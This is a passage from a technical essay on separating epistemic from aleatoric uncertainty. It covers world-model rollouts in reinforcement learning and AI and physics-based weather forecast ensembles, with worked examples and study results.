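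Five networks take about five times the training and memory of one. The rollouts don't have to take longer, because each step of a rollout uses only one network. A design that needs less training and memory puts several output heads on one shared network. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, used five heads in a robot world model and trained each on its own resampled data. But all five heads use the same internal description of the robot's situation, so an error in that description affects all of them.

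### The entropy version

Some outcomes are categories, such as whether a door opens. For these, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Depeweg and colleagues' split then works as follows:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the models' separate entropies.
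- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose every model gives a door a 50 percent chance of opening. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead half the models give the door a 99 percent chance and the other half 1 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. The agent should expect to learn that much about which model is right by trying the door, whereas in the first case it would learn nothing about that.

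*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) lists several later methods that adopted this split. Entropy ignores how far apart the outcomes are, which limits its use in planning. Models that disagree about whether the robot stops 1 cm or 10 m past a line can get the same score as models that disagree about whether it stops 1 cm or 2 cm past it.

### What the PETS experiments tested

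Chua and colleagues built PETS by combining parts that existed before 2018. On four simulated control tasks, the agent matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method without a world model, in fewer than 100 trials per task. In the half-cheetah task, where a two-legged simulated robot learns to run, PETS needed about 125 times less experience than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, another standard method.

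Chua and colleagues then varied the type of model and the way the planner carried uncertainty forward. A single network without a noise term did worse than the three types ranked earlier. One way of carrying uncertainty forward, moment matching, replaces the rollouts at every step with fresh draws from a bell curve of the same mean and variance. It was unreliable on the half-cheetah. The method can go wrong if, for example, half the rollouts pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, because the bell curve then puts most of the new draws inside the pillar.

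Modeling uncertainty also reduced the harm from planning too far ahead. On the half-cheetah, a planner that followed a single average prediction did badly when its horizon was too long, while the probabilistic version lost little performance. As the probabilistic planner's rollouts spread apart, later actions make less difference to the expected reward, so the planner in effect ignores the part of the future it can't predict. The probabilistic ensemble also performed better and more consistently when Chua and colleagues added random noise to the agent's actions.

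All these experiments measured reward. The planner maximised the average reward over all its rollouts. It never used the epistemic estimate separately, and Chua and colleagues left that for later work. Their results are therefore good evidence that planning with several probabilistic networks helps, but they don't show whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty accurately.

### A new model at every step, or one for the whole rollout

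The two versions of PETS from earlier sections are called TS1 and TS∞. TS1 draws a new model at every step of a rollout, and TS∞ keeps one model to the end.

The robot in the corridor still gets random sideways pushes of σ = 1 cm per step, but suppose it now has five models, which predict steady drifts of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 cm per step. These drifts have a variance τ² of 0.5 cm². In TS1 the drift is drawn afresh at each step, so it behaves like extra random noise, and the variance after H steps is H(σ² + τ²). In TS∞ each rollout keeps the same drift, so a drift of 1 cm per step adds up to H cm after H steps, and the variance is Hσ² + H²τ².

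| Steps H | Random pushes alone | TS1 spread | TS∞ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 25 | 5 cm | 6.1 cm | 18.4 cm |
| 100 | 10 cm | 12.2 cm | 71.4 cm |

If the model with a drift of 0.5 cm is the right one, the robot will on average be 50 cm off the centre line after 100 steps. That is about four spreads away under TS1 but less than one under TS∞. The real floor's physics stay the same throughout the drive, so a rollout that represents one possible floor has to keep one model rather than switch among the five.

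TS∞ also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty by grouping the rollouts by model and comparing the variance within and between groups. In TS1, each rollout mixes predictions from different models, so the planner can't group them this way. It could still record how much the models disagree at each step, but not how far apart their rollouts would have ended up if each model had been used on its own.

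TS1 is nevertheless the version in common use, as Frauenknecht and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. An earlier paper from the same group, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025), criticises TS1 for spreading too widely rather than too little, because its aim is rollouts that imitate real experience closely enough to train a policy on. Both criticisms are correct. After 25 steps, TS1 gives a spread of 6.1 cm, which is too wide for training a policy, where the right spread is 5 cm, and too narrow for estimating the risk of hitting a wall, where the right spread is 18.4 cm.

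Their own method, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of the true distribution. It combines them into one estimate and draws the next state from that. It also keeps a running total of the information lost to disagreement between the networks, which the agent uses to decide when to end the rollout. On a simulated hopping robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 in two earlier methods. However, the method assumes that the networks' errors average out to almost zero wherever the agent uses them, so if all five networks err in the same direction, Infoprop's estimate will too.

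### Gaussian processes and dropout

A Gaussian process replaces the set of networks with a probability distribution over functions. Developers specify in advance how smoothly outcomes should vary with the state and action, and the calculation gives more weight to functions that fit the data. The remaining variance is epistemic, and it grows with distance from the data until it reaches a ceiling, rather than taking arbitrary values far from the data. PILCO, an early agent that learned control tasks from very little data, used this method.

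Gaussian processes are hard to use mainly because their computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Chua and colleagues found that an agent with a Gaussian process slightly outperformed PETS at balancing a pole on a cart, but they couldn't feasibly run it on the three larger tasks. The smoothness assumption also fits many robots poorly, because their motion changes abruptly when a foot hits the floor. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that agents of this type assume the same amount of random noise everywhere.

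Dropout takes much less computation. It switches off a random set of a network's units at each training step. A successor to PILCO also leaves it on during prediction, so one network makes a different prediction each time, and the variance of these predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But Huang and colleagues note that this variance depends heavily on the network's size and on the dropout rate, the share of units switched off.

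In Zymla and colleagues' robot model, after the same initial training, the uncertainty estimate two steps into a rollout was 0.083 with a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.179 with 0.4 and 0.385 with 0.8. Some of that increase may be real, since a network that loses 80 percent of its units probably predicts worse. But Zymla and colleagues preferred the five heads because the developer chooses the dropout rate rather than deriving it from the data.

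### Epistemic neural networks

A single network can also represent epistemic uncertainty if it predicts several outcomes together. In Wen and colleagues' example, the two beliefs about a coin gave identical probabilities for one toss but very different ones for ten. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a network assigns a picture a 50 percent chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50 percent chance of "duck". If the picture is ambiguous, two people labelling it independently will disagree half the time. If the picture is clear but the network hasn't learned to distinguish rabbits from ducks, the two labels will match, but the network can't predict which label people will choose. An ordinary network gives the same output in both cases, but one that predicts the two labels together can represent the difference.

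The paper's design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one. Its effect on the prediction depends on an extra random input, the index. Each index value therefore acts like one member of an ensemble, and a rollout can keep one value throughout, as TS∞ keeps one model. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, an image network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, despite having fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the advantage in joint predictions persisted on images unlike the training data.

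### Predicting pairs of outcomes

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train on pairs directly. For each input x, the training data contain two independent outcomes, and the network predicts the first, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If the network already has the right probabilities, seeing one outcome doesn't improve its prediction of the other. If seeing it does help, the network was missing something. The epistemic variance of the probability of an outcome y is

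V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

Suppose a network can't tell apart two types of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. It predicts heads with a probability of 0.5. After seeing one head, it should raise this to 0.82, because the coin is probably the first type. V is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance of the true probabilities around 0.5. For a fair coin, V is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a network is calibrated on pairs, its V equals, on average, the squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones.

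This method detects a kind of ignorance that an ensemble misses. The robot described earlier had a model with no input for wetness, although 5 percent of its recorded stops were on wet road. With enough data, every network in an ensemble would predict the same 4.3 percent collision risk, and their disagreement would be close to zero. But if the records came in pairs of stops on the same road in the same weather, a network would learn that after one collision in a pair, the chance of a second is 82 percent. The formula then gives the 4.3 percent a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, a sign to the planner that the model is missing an important condition.

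Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The networks predicted what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added extra categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
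|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network designed to keep unlike inputs apart | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of that error did not change. The pair methods were close to correct in both versions.

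Another experiment used a navigation task in which agents can take a shortcut across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The network learned from pairs of paths by experts who always knew where the patch was, but the network could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, seeing an expert cross at one place made the network assign a higher probability to the same crossing in the second path, because the first crossing showed that the ice there was safe. Rejecting paths with this pattern left only the routes around the lake, whereas an ordinary imitator would have crossed at random.

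For world models, the pairs are hard to get. A simulator can return to the same state and run the action again, but a real robot can only approximate this, for example by braking twice on the same stretch of road. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those in the training data. If no pair came from a wet road, the network would have no data showing that one collision there makes another more likely.

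### When one model's rollouts do contain epistemic uncertainty

A sequence model, which predicts each outcome from everything before it, extends this idea from pairs to whole rollouts. Suppose developers train one on the records of many coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After n flips with h heads, the best prediction for the next flip is a probability of heads of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

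When the model generates 100 flips of a new coin, it gives the first flip a 1/2 probability of heads. That probability rises to 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two in a row, so each rollout soon settles into the behaviour of a coin with one particular bias. Over many rollouts, every total from 0 to 100 heads is equally likely, and the share of heads has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A model that gave every flip a probability of 1/2 would produce a standard deviation of only 5 points, so nearly all of the larger spread comes from not knowing the bias. Real data reduce this uncertainty. If the model is first given 50 real flips with 40 heads, the share of heads in its long rollouts centres on 79 percent with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

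Although these rollouts come from a single network, they reflect epistemic uncertainty, and more of them give a better estimate of it. They are an exception to the claim that one model's rollouts can't measure what the agent doesn't know. The exception applies only if the model updates its predictions on its own generated outcomes as evidence about the environment, as the coin model does when it raises the probability of heads after generating a head. The model must also have trained on many environments that differ in the unknown respect, the real environment must be like one of them, and the model's predictions must be close to the best possible given the history.

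*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) uses such rollouts to choose actions. In its setting, a service tries different actions on different users and sees only the outcome of the action each user received. The sequence model generates the missing outcomes one by one, conditioning each on the real and generated outcomes before it. The service then picks the action with the best average outcome in the completed table of users and actions. Each completed table is a draw from the posterior, the probability distribution over what might be true given the data. Choosing by one such draw is called Thompson sampling, and it picks each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best. The paper proves that the error of these draws depends on how much worse the model predicts than an ideal one, even when the agent's own past choices determined which outcomes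 it has seen. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to users with different known characteristics.

The delivery robot's original model, p(s′ | s, a), doesn't qualify, because it conditions only on the current state and action. If the wheels slipped at one step of a rollout, they would be no more likely to slip at the next, unless the state recorded the slip. But suppose the developers trained a model with memory on logs from 500 buildings, 15 of which had slippery floors. In about 3 percent of its rollouts in a new building, the wheels would slip and keep slipping, which would give the planner some warning about waxed floors before the robot drove onto one.

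If none of the 500 buildings had a slippery floor, the wheels would still grip in every rollout. The rollouts reflect uncertainty about which familiar kind of building the robot is in, but not about whether the network has learned those kinds correctly or whether other kinds exist.

### Can the two kinds be separated in practice?

Critics argue that the standard estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measure the same thing. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a test of the entropy split on a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet, where the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones. If the two estimates are interchangeable,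 labelling one "epistemic" gives the planner no extra information.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) identifies one cause of mislabelled uncertainty. A network's noise term widens to cover errors in its mean, as it did for the single stopping model, whose variance rose from 1 to 5 m². If five networks all make that error, each learns a variance of 5 m², and the split classifies all of it as aleatoric. The total is correct, but 4 m² of it comes from errors in the mean. An agent that relies on the label would conclude that collecting more data is pointless, even though more data or a better model could remove that part.

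One experiment tested a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble failed to follow the curve, overestimated the noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues' other objection concerns the variance between networks. A deep ensemble shows how much the result depends on the random start of training, but not how much it would change with different data. To measure both, they trained networks on 20 new datasets with 10 random starts each. An ensemble of 10 networks captured only the variance due to the random starts. Bootstrap ensembles also fell short, because resampling can't add data that wasn't collected. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for bias on held-out data. Treating the estimates as lower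 bounds is a sensible default, but they aren't guaranteed to be, since Huang and colleagues showed that dropout can also give high uncertainty where data are plentiful.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty little more than the aleatoric estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two categories can hold.

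Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate the correct epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at every point. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance among plausible functions, the two correct values had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Noisy data leave more functions plausible, so some correlation is expected and doesn't indicate failure. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the correct figure. One method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates ranked every point in the same order.

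This also weakens some of the evidence for proposed improvements. *HybridFlow* (2025), a single model that estimates both kinds of uncertainty, treats a near-zero correlation between the two as a sign of success. But Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It trains separate parts of the network for the two kinds, one on prediction error and the other on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This lowered the correlation. The aleatoric estimates also followed known ambiguity, while the epistemic estimates responded more to error and to the amount of data.

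Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods of estimating uncertainty. The rank correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. They included the model's own bias in the correct epistemic uncertainty. Every method's estimates matched the variance among plausible functions better than they matched this fuller measure, which supports Jiménez and colleagues' point about bias. The tests used single predictions from tabular data rather than rollouts, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether an estimate is the right size.

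In a separate test, the researchers trained models on white wines and checked whether the estimates of epistemic uncertainty picked out red ones. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, and an ensemble of neural networks separated the two with an AUC of 0.97. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds differed mainly in how their measurements combined. The ensemble's AUC fell to 0.67. The two methods with the most accurate estimates overall scored about 0.54, close to chance, although a classifier trained to tell red from white reached 0.95. A waxed floor could pose a similar problem for a robot if every sensor reading is ordinary and only the combination is new.

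## Weather forecasting: varying the start and varying the model

Weather services have run forecast ensembles for more than 30 years and can check the spread against each day's weather, a record few robot developers have. Forecasters found early on that rollouts of one model from slightly different starting states usually spread too little, and that varying the model as well brought them closer to the right spread. With recent AI models, however, rollouts of a single trained network often have about the right spread on average.

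### Why different starting states were not enough

A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on observations and an earlier forecast. Errors in the analysis grow at a rate that depends on the weather that day, so a week-ahead forecast made on Monday may be dependable while one made on Thursday is nearly worthless. A weather service can find out which kind of forecast it has by running its model from several slightly different starting states and seeing how far the rollouts separate.

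Palmer, who helped build the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes its development in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018). Finding useful perturbations was hard. When Palmer's colleague Tony Hollingsworth added random noise to the starting state, the noise died away instead of growing, because the model smoothed out small-scale differences. ECMWF therefore computed the small changes that would grow fastest over the first two days, known as singular vectors, and began running an ensemble based on them in late 1992.

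The spread was still somewhat too small by day 7 outside the tropics, and far too small by day 3 within them. Larger perturbations could have corrected the spread at day 7 but would have made it too large in the first days of the forecast.

Suppose the starting temperature is typically off by 0.5 °C, existing errors grow by 22 percent a day, and the model adds a new, independent error of 0.35 °C each day. Rollouts that differ only in their starting states reproduce the growth of the starting error but not the errors the model adds.

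| Day | Actual error | Spread from realistic starting perturbations | Spread from perturbations enlarged to fit day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 °C | 0.50 °C | 0.70 °C |
| 1 | 0.70 °C | 0.61 °C | 0.85 °C |
| 3 | 1.18 °C | 0.91 °C | 1.27 °C |
| 7 | 2.80 °C | 2.01 °C | 2.80 °C |

The enlarged perturbations make the spread 39 percent too wide at the start. If each rollout instead starts with a realistic perturbation and gets a random one of 0.35 °C every day, the spread across rollouts matches the error on every day. ECMWF did something similar.

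### Random changes to the model's physics

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. These formulas are a major source of model error. One way to represent that error is to change the numbers in the formulas between rollouts. Britain's Met Office was doing this for climate projections in the early 1990s.

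Palmer thought changing only the numbers in the formulas would give too little spread, because the formulas themselves would stay the same. He had helped write the one for the drag that mountains exert on the air. It relied on a very simple theory of waves, and no choice of numbers would make up for what that theory left out. Martin Miller, who worked on the model's physics at ECMWF, objected that the formulas for clouds, radiation and turbulence have to balance one another, and that changing the numbers in one upsets the balance.

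So they perturbed the combined effect of all the formulas. If the formulas together warm a box by 1 °C, one rollout might warm it by 1.2 °C and another by 0.7 °C. Meteorologists call such methods stochastic physics. The method did well in ECMWF's tests, and Palmer reports that a refined version improved probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) studies the same choice in a toy atmosphere where the truth is known. The atmosphere has 8 large-scale variables, each coupled to 32 small, fast ones. The forecast model contains only the large ones and approximates the effect of the small ones. From each of 300 true states, the researchers made 20 perturbed starts and ran each 20 times with different random model errors, so they could measure the two sources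 of spread separately.

One of their methods fitted a cubic formula for the missing effect and drew its four coefficients from the range that the data left plausible. With plenty of data, that range became very narrow, so the rollouts used nearly identical coefficients, even though the formula still left out most of the fast variation. This supports Palmer's objection to perturbing only the numbers. Adding random errors to the formula worked better, especially when each error persisted for a while instead of being drawn again at every step. Persistent errors made the rollouts separate faster early on and brought their spread closer to the actual forecast error.

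### The spread-error ratio

To check an ensemble, forecasters collect many past forecasts and compare two numbers:

spread = √(average variance among the rollouts)

error = √(average squared difference between the rollouts' mean and what happened)

The spread-error ratio is the standard deviation of the rollouts divided by the root-mean-square error of their mean. It should be close to 1 because, in a good ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more rollout. If N rollouts have variance σ², the expected squared error of their mean is σ²(1 + 1/N). With 50 rollouts, the ratio should be 0.99.

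A related check, the rank histogram, sorts the rollouts from lowest to highest and records where the real value falls among them. With 50 rollouts there are 51 possible positions, and each should occur equally often over many forecasts. A U-shaped histogram means the real value falls near or beyond the ends of the range too often, so the ensemble is underdispersed (its spread is too narrow). A hump in the middle means the spread is too wide.

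Both checks are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the forecasts have a spread of 1 °C and an error of 2 °C, and the other half have a spread of 2 °C and an error of 1 °C. The overall ratio of spread to error is exactly 1, even though every forecast has the wrong spread.

Palmer compared ensemble forecasts from three weather services for 2016, using the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its error, while the British and American ensembles were underdispersed, meaning their spread was too small for their error. ECMWF's ensemble also became clearly underdispersed when it switched off the singular vectors used to perturb its starting conditions. Neither stochastic physics nor good starting perturbations could replace the other.

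### The Huge Ensembles experiment

In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of varying AI weather forecasts: changing the starting state and changing the model. Their neural network predicts 74 weather variables around the globe six hours ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next input. It learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's past weather. The network is deterministic, so any spread among forecasts has to come from different starting states or different networks.

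To vary the model, the researchers trained a deep ensemble of 34 networks, each from scratch. Each network has 1.1 billion weights and took 16 hours to train on 256 GPUs.

They varied the start with bred vectors, a method that the American weather service introduced at about the same time as ECMWF's singular vectors. They added random noise to the state 12 hours before the start of the forecast and ran the network for one step with and without the noise. They then rescaled the difference between the two predictions and used it as the perturbation for the next step. After a few rounds, the perturbation had become a pattern that the network tends to amplify. They added this pattern to the starting state to get one perturbed start and subtracted it to get another.

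They compared three designs on 52 forecasts, one for each week of 2018, and then tested the combined design on forecasts from all of 2020.

| Design | Rollouts | Where the spread was too small |
|---|---|---|
| 29 networks, one starting state | 29 | Early in the forecast |
| One network, 58 starting states | 58 | Around days 3 to 5 |
| 29 networks, two starting states each | 58 | Early in the forecast for most variables (2020), with a ratio approaching 1 later |

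The 29 networks started from the same state, so their rollouts took time to separate, even though the analysis contained error from the start. The 58 rollouts from one network differed from the start but lacked the differences between networks, which matter more as model error builds up. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the perturbation size was a tuning choice and larger perturbations might have helped the single network on days 3 to 5. But as ECMWF had found, a size that suits the middle of the forecast can be wrong for the beginning.

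Mahesh and colleagues chose 29 networks because, when they tested sets of 4 to 34, the spread at day 5 levelled off at about 29. So 29 networks seem enough to represent the range that this design and training data produce. They don't represent networks with a different design or different training data, and the test would not have revealed an error shared by all 34.

The size of the networks also affected the spread. In a simpler test with nine starting times, networks with 1.1 billion weights had a better spread-error ratio than networks with 218 million or 48 million. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that small networks blur out small perturbations, much as ECMWF's early model damped Hollingsworth's noise. They also avoided training the networks on several steps of their own predictions, because they thought this would blur the forecasts. In Singh's robot models, such training made nearby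 rollouts converge.

### What 7,424 rollouts added

In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) started each of the same 29 networks from 256 perturbed states, which gave 7,424 rollouts. They ran this ensemble for every day of June, July and August 2023, forecasting 15 days ahead each time. One day's ensemble took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors, and the results filled about two petabytes.

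The forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, shows the effect of the extra rollouts. On 13 August, 10 of the smaller ensemble's 58 rollouts predicted temperatures above a threshold for extreme heat ten days later, a probability of 17 percent. In the large ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 did, or 18 percent. The 95 percent interval for sampling error shrank from 8.6–28 percent to 17.1–18.9 percent, close to the elevenfold narrowing that the square-root rule predicts for 128 times as many rollouts.

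The narrower interval does not make 18 percent the right probability. Across the whole summer, the large ensemble's spread, error and reliability (how often events happened compared with their forecast probability) were about the same as the small one's. An overall score for probability forecasts improved by less than 5 percent. Mahesh and colleagues state that the extra rollouts reduce sampling uncertainty but do not change uncertainty about the starting state or the model.

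The extra rollouts were useful for rare events. On 23 August 2023, the heat index in Kansas City, which combines temperature and humidity, was 43 °C. In forecasts made ten days earlier, none of the rollouts in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble matched both the temperature and the humidity, but some of the 7,424 did. Researchers can study the matching rollouts to learn how such a heatwave develops, but forecasters have less use for them because nobody knows in advance which of the 7,424 will be right.

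The large ensemble also reveals model error in the tails, where 50 rollouts are too few. If the real weather behaved like one more rollout, it would be warmer than all 50 of ECMWF's in 2 percent of cases (1 in 51) and warmer than all 7,424 of the AI ensemble's in 0.013 percent. Mahesh and colleagues counted only places and times that were warmer than usual, which roughly doubles both figures. The real weather was warmer than every ECMWF rollout in 3.5 percent of these cases, about what a perfectly calibrated ensemble of that size would miss. The AI ensemble missed far fewer, but it missed 0.32 percent that ECMWF's ensemble covered. Those misses alone are more than ten times the number expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the average of the AI rollouts may be biased in some of these cases.

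### Four models and a source of noise

Google DeepMind's FGN combines several models with randomness within each. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks separately and ran 14 rollouts on each, for 56 in all. Each rollout uses one network throughout, as in the TS∞ version of PETS, so differences between the four groups can represent epistemic uncertainty.

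For aleatoric uncertainty, FGN draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step and feeds them into all the layers of the network. Because these numbers alter the calculation in the same way all over the globe, they push the network towards changes that fit together, such as a storm taking a more northerly track. Separate noise at each location could make one town warmer and the next one colder for no reason. Alet and colleagues think the shared numbers are why FGN predicts regional patterns well, even though its training scored each location separately.

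The training penalty is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule that developers can compute directly from rollouts. If x and x′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is what happened, the score is

average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

and lower is better. Suppose a storm will bring either 0 or 10 mm of rain, with equal chance. A model that always predicts 5 mm scores 5. A model that predicts 0 half the time and 10 the other half has an average miss of 5 too, but its draws differ by 5 on average, so it scores 2.5. The second term rewards spread, and the first term penalises spread that moves the draws away from what happens. Training on this score gives a network a direct reason to get its spread right, which the networks in Huge Ensembles didn't have, since their training penalised only squared error.

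FGN's spread-error ratio was close to 1 throughout the 15-day forecasts for 2023. Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, on many combinations of weather variable, height and lead time. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9 percent of them, by an average of 6.5 percent.

The researchers also had to replace one of their trained networks because some of its rollouts for 2022 became unstable. They found the problem by comparing the fine detail in its average forecasts with that in real weather. They retrained it from a different random start, and the new network behaved normally. A developer who trains only one network could also get an unstable one, though the same comparison would work on a single network.

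### Single models with about the right spread

Using four networks accounts for only part of FGN's advantage over GenCast. Alet and colleagues also tested a single network of the same size as GenCast, with the same 12-hour step and no training on its own rollouts. It still beat GenCast on more than 90 percent of the combinations, by 2.7 percent on average. Training on up to eight steps of its own predictions raised the share of combinations to 99 percent and the average improvement to 4 percent. The remaining gain, from 4 to 6.5 percent, came from using larger networks, a shorter time step and four networks instead of one.

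Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) trained a single model to turn random noise into a realistic next state of the weather, using the same method as image generators. They perturb the starting state and draw fresh noise at each step. In forecasts for 2019, GenCast's spread-error ratio was usually close to 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat. It outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 measures.

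In the same study, Price and colleagues ran GraphCast, a deterministic AI model, from starting states with the same perturbations as GenCast and some extra ones. These did not give GraphCast's forecasts enough spread, so the forecasts were consistently overconfident. GenCast, a single model trained to predict a range of outcomes, came close to having enough spread. This fits the other results well, although the two models differ in more than their use of noise.

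Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet 3, another single model that uses noise, mainly on the CRPS, with 16 rollouts at a time, and tested it with 50. The spread was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours, then too narrow, and gradually became about right. Its forecasts were almost as accurate as GenCast's. Ensembles are hard to judge at short lead times, however, because forecasters usually compare each one with a single analysis as if that analysis were exactly right. Price and colleagues note that this favours ensembles with too little spread at the beginning.

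These results are strong evidence that a single model's spread need not be too small. They agree with the earlier argument that a proper scoring rule teaches a model to include its own typical errors in its noise. Weather suits this kind of training unusually well. Networks can learn from about 40 years of global data, and the next day's weather usually resembles something in those data. Forecasters don't act on the atmosphere, so a forecast doesn't lead the model into states that its data never covered. They also don't search through thousands of plans for the one whose forecast looks best, as a robot's planner does, so they don't select for the model's mistakes.

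At longer range, a single model's spread can still be too small. *SimCast-S2S* (Dang and Mamalakis, 2026) describes an AI model that predicts rainfall three to four weeks ahead. In tests on 2021 to 2025 with ensembles of 100 forecasts, its rank histograms were U-shaped, which means too little spread. So were those of ECMWF's long-range ensemble. Generating more forecasts from the AI model, at about 12 seconds each, wouldn't have widened its spread. In both ensembles, spread was larger when the error was larger, so it still helped distinguish reliable forecasts from unreliable ones.

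Using several models doesn't guarantee enough spread either. Palmer cites a 20-member American ensemble that combined several detailed regional models and still had far too little spread in its forecasts of heavy rain on radar.

Weather services now use both approaches. In July 2025, ECMWF began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based ensemble. AIFS ENS uses one network with injected noise, trained on a version of the CRPS. In December 2025, the American weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own AI ensemble and a combined one that pools 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. The AI and physics-based forecasts come from very different models, so they are less likely to share errors than forecasts from several networks of one design.

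### Extremes, seen and unseen

A good average ratio is weak evidence of how well an ensemble forecasts the most dangerous weather, because extremes make up so few of the cases. In Huge Ensembles, the 58-member version had good overall scores for wind and temperature. But in the winter of 2021–22, when it gave extreme wind or cold a probability above 70 percent ten days ahead, the event happened less often than forecast. Such confident forecasts made up under 1 percent of all forecasts for temperature and under 0.1 percent for wind, so the errors barely affected the average.

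GenCast and FGN did well on moderate extremes. Price and colleagues considered temperatures in the top 0.01 percent for the place and season, which they describe as a seven-year high. For a user whose cost of preparing is one twentieth of the loss from being unprepared, GenCast's one-day forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's ensemble. FGN matched GenCast on such temperatures and did better on wind. However, 40 years of global training data include many seven-year highs.

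For their 2025 paper *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, a predecessor of FourCastNet 3. The resulting models predicted everyday global weather about as well as one trained on all the data, but they could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the models still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

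A developer who checked the censored network's scores on average weather would have found no sign of this gap. Training more networks on the same data might not help much, because that data contains no strong storms.

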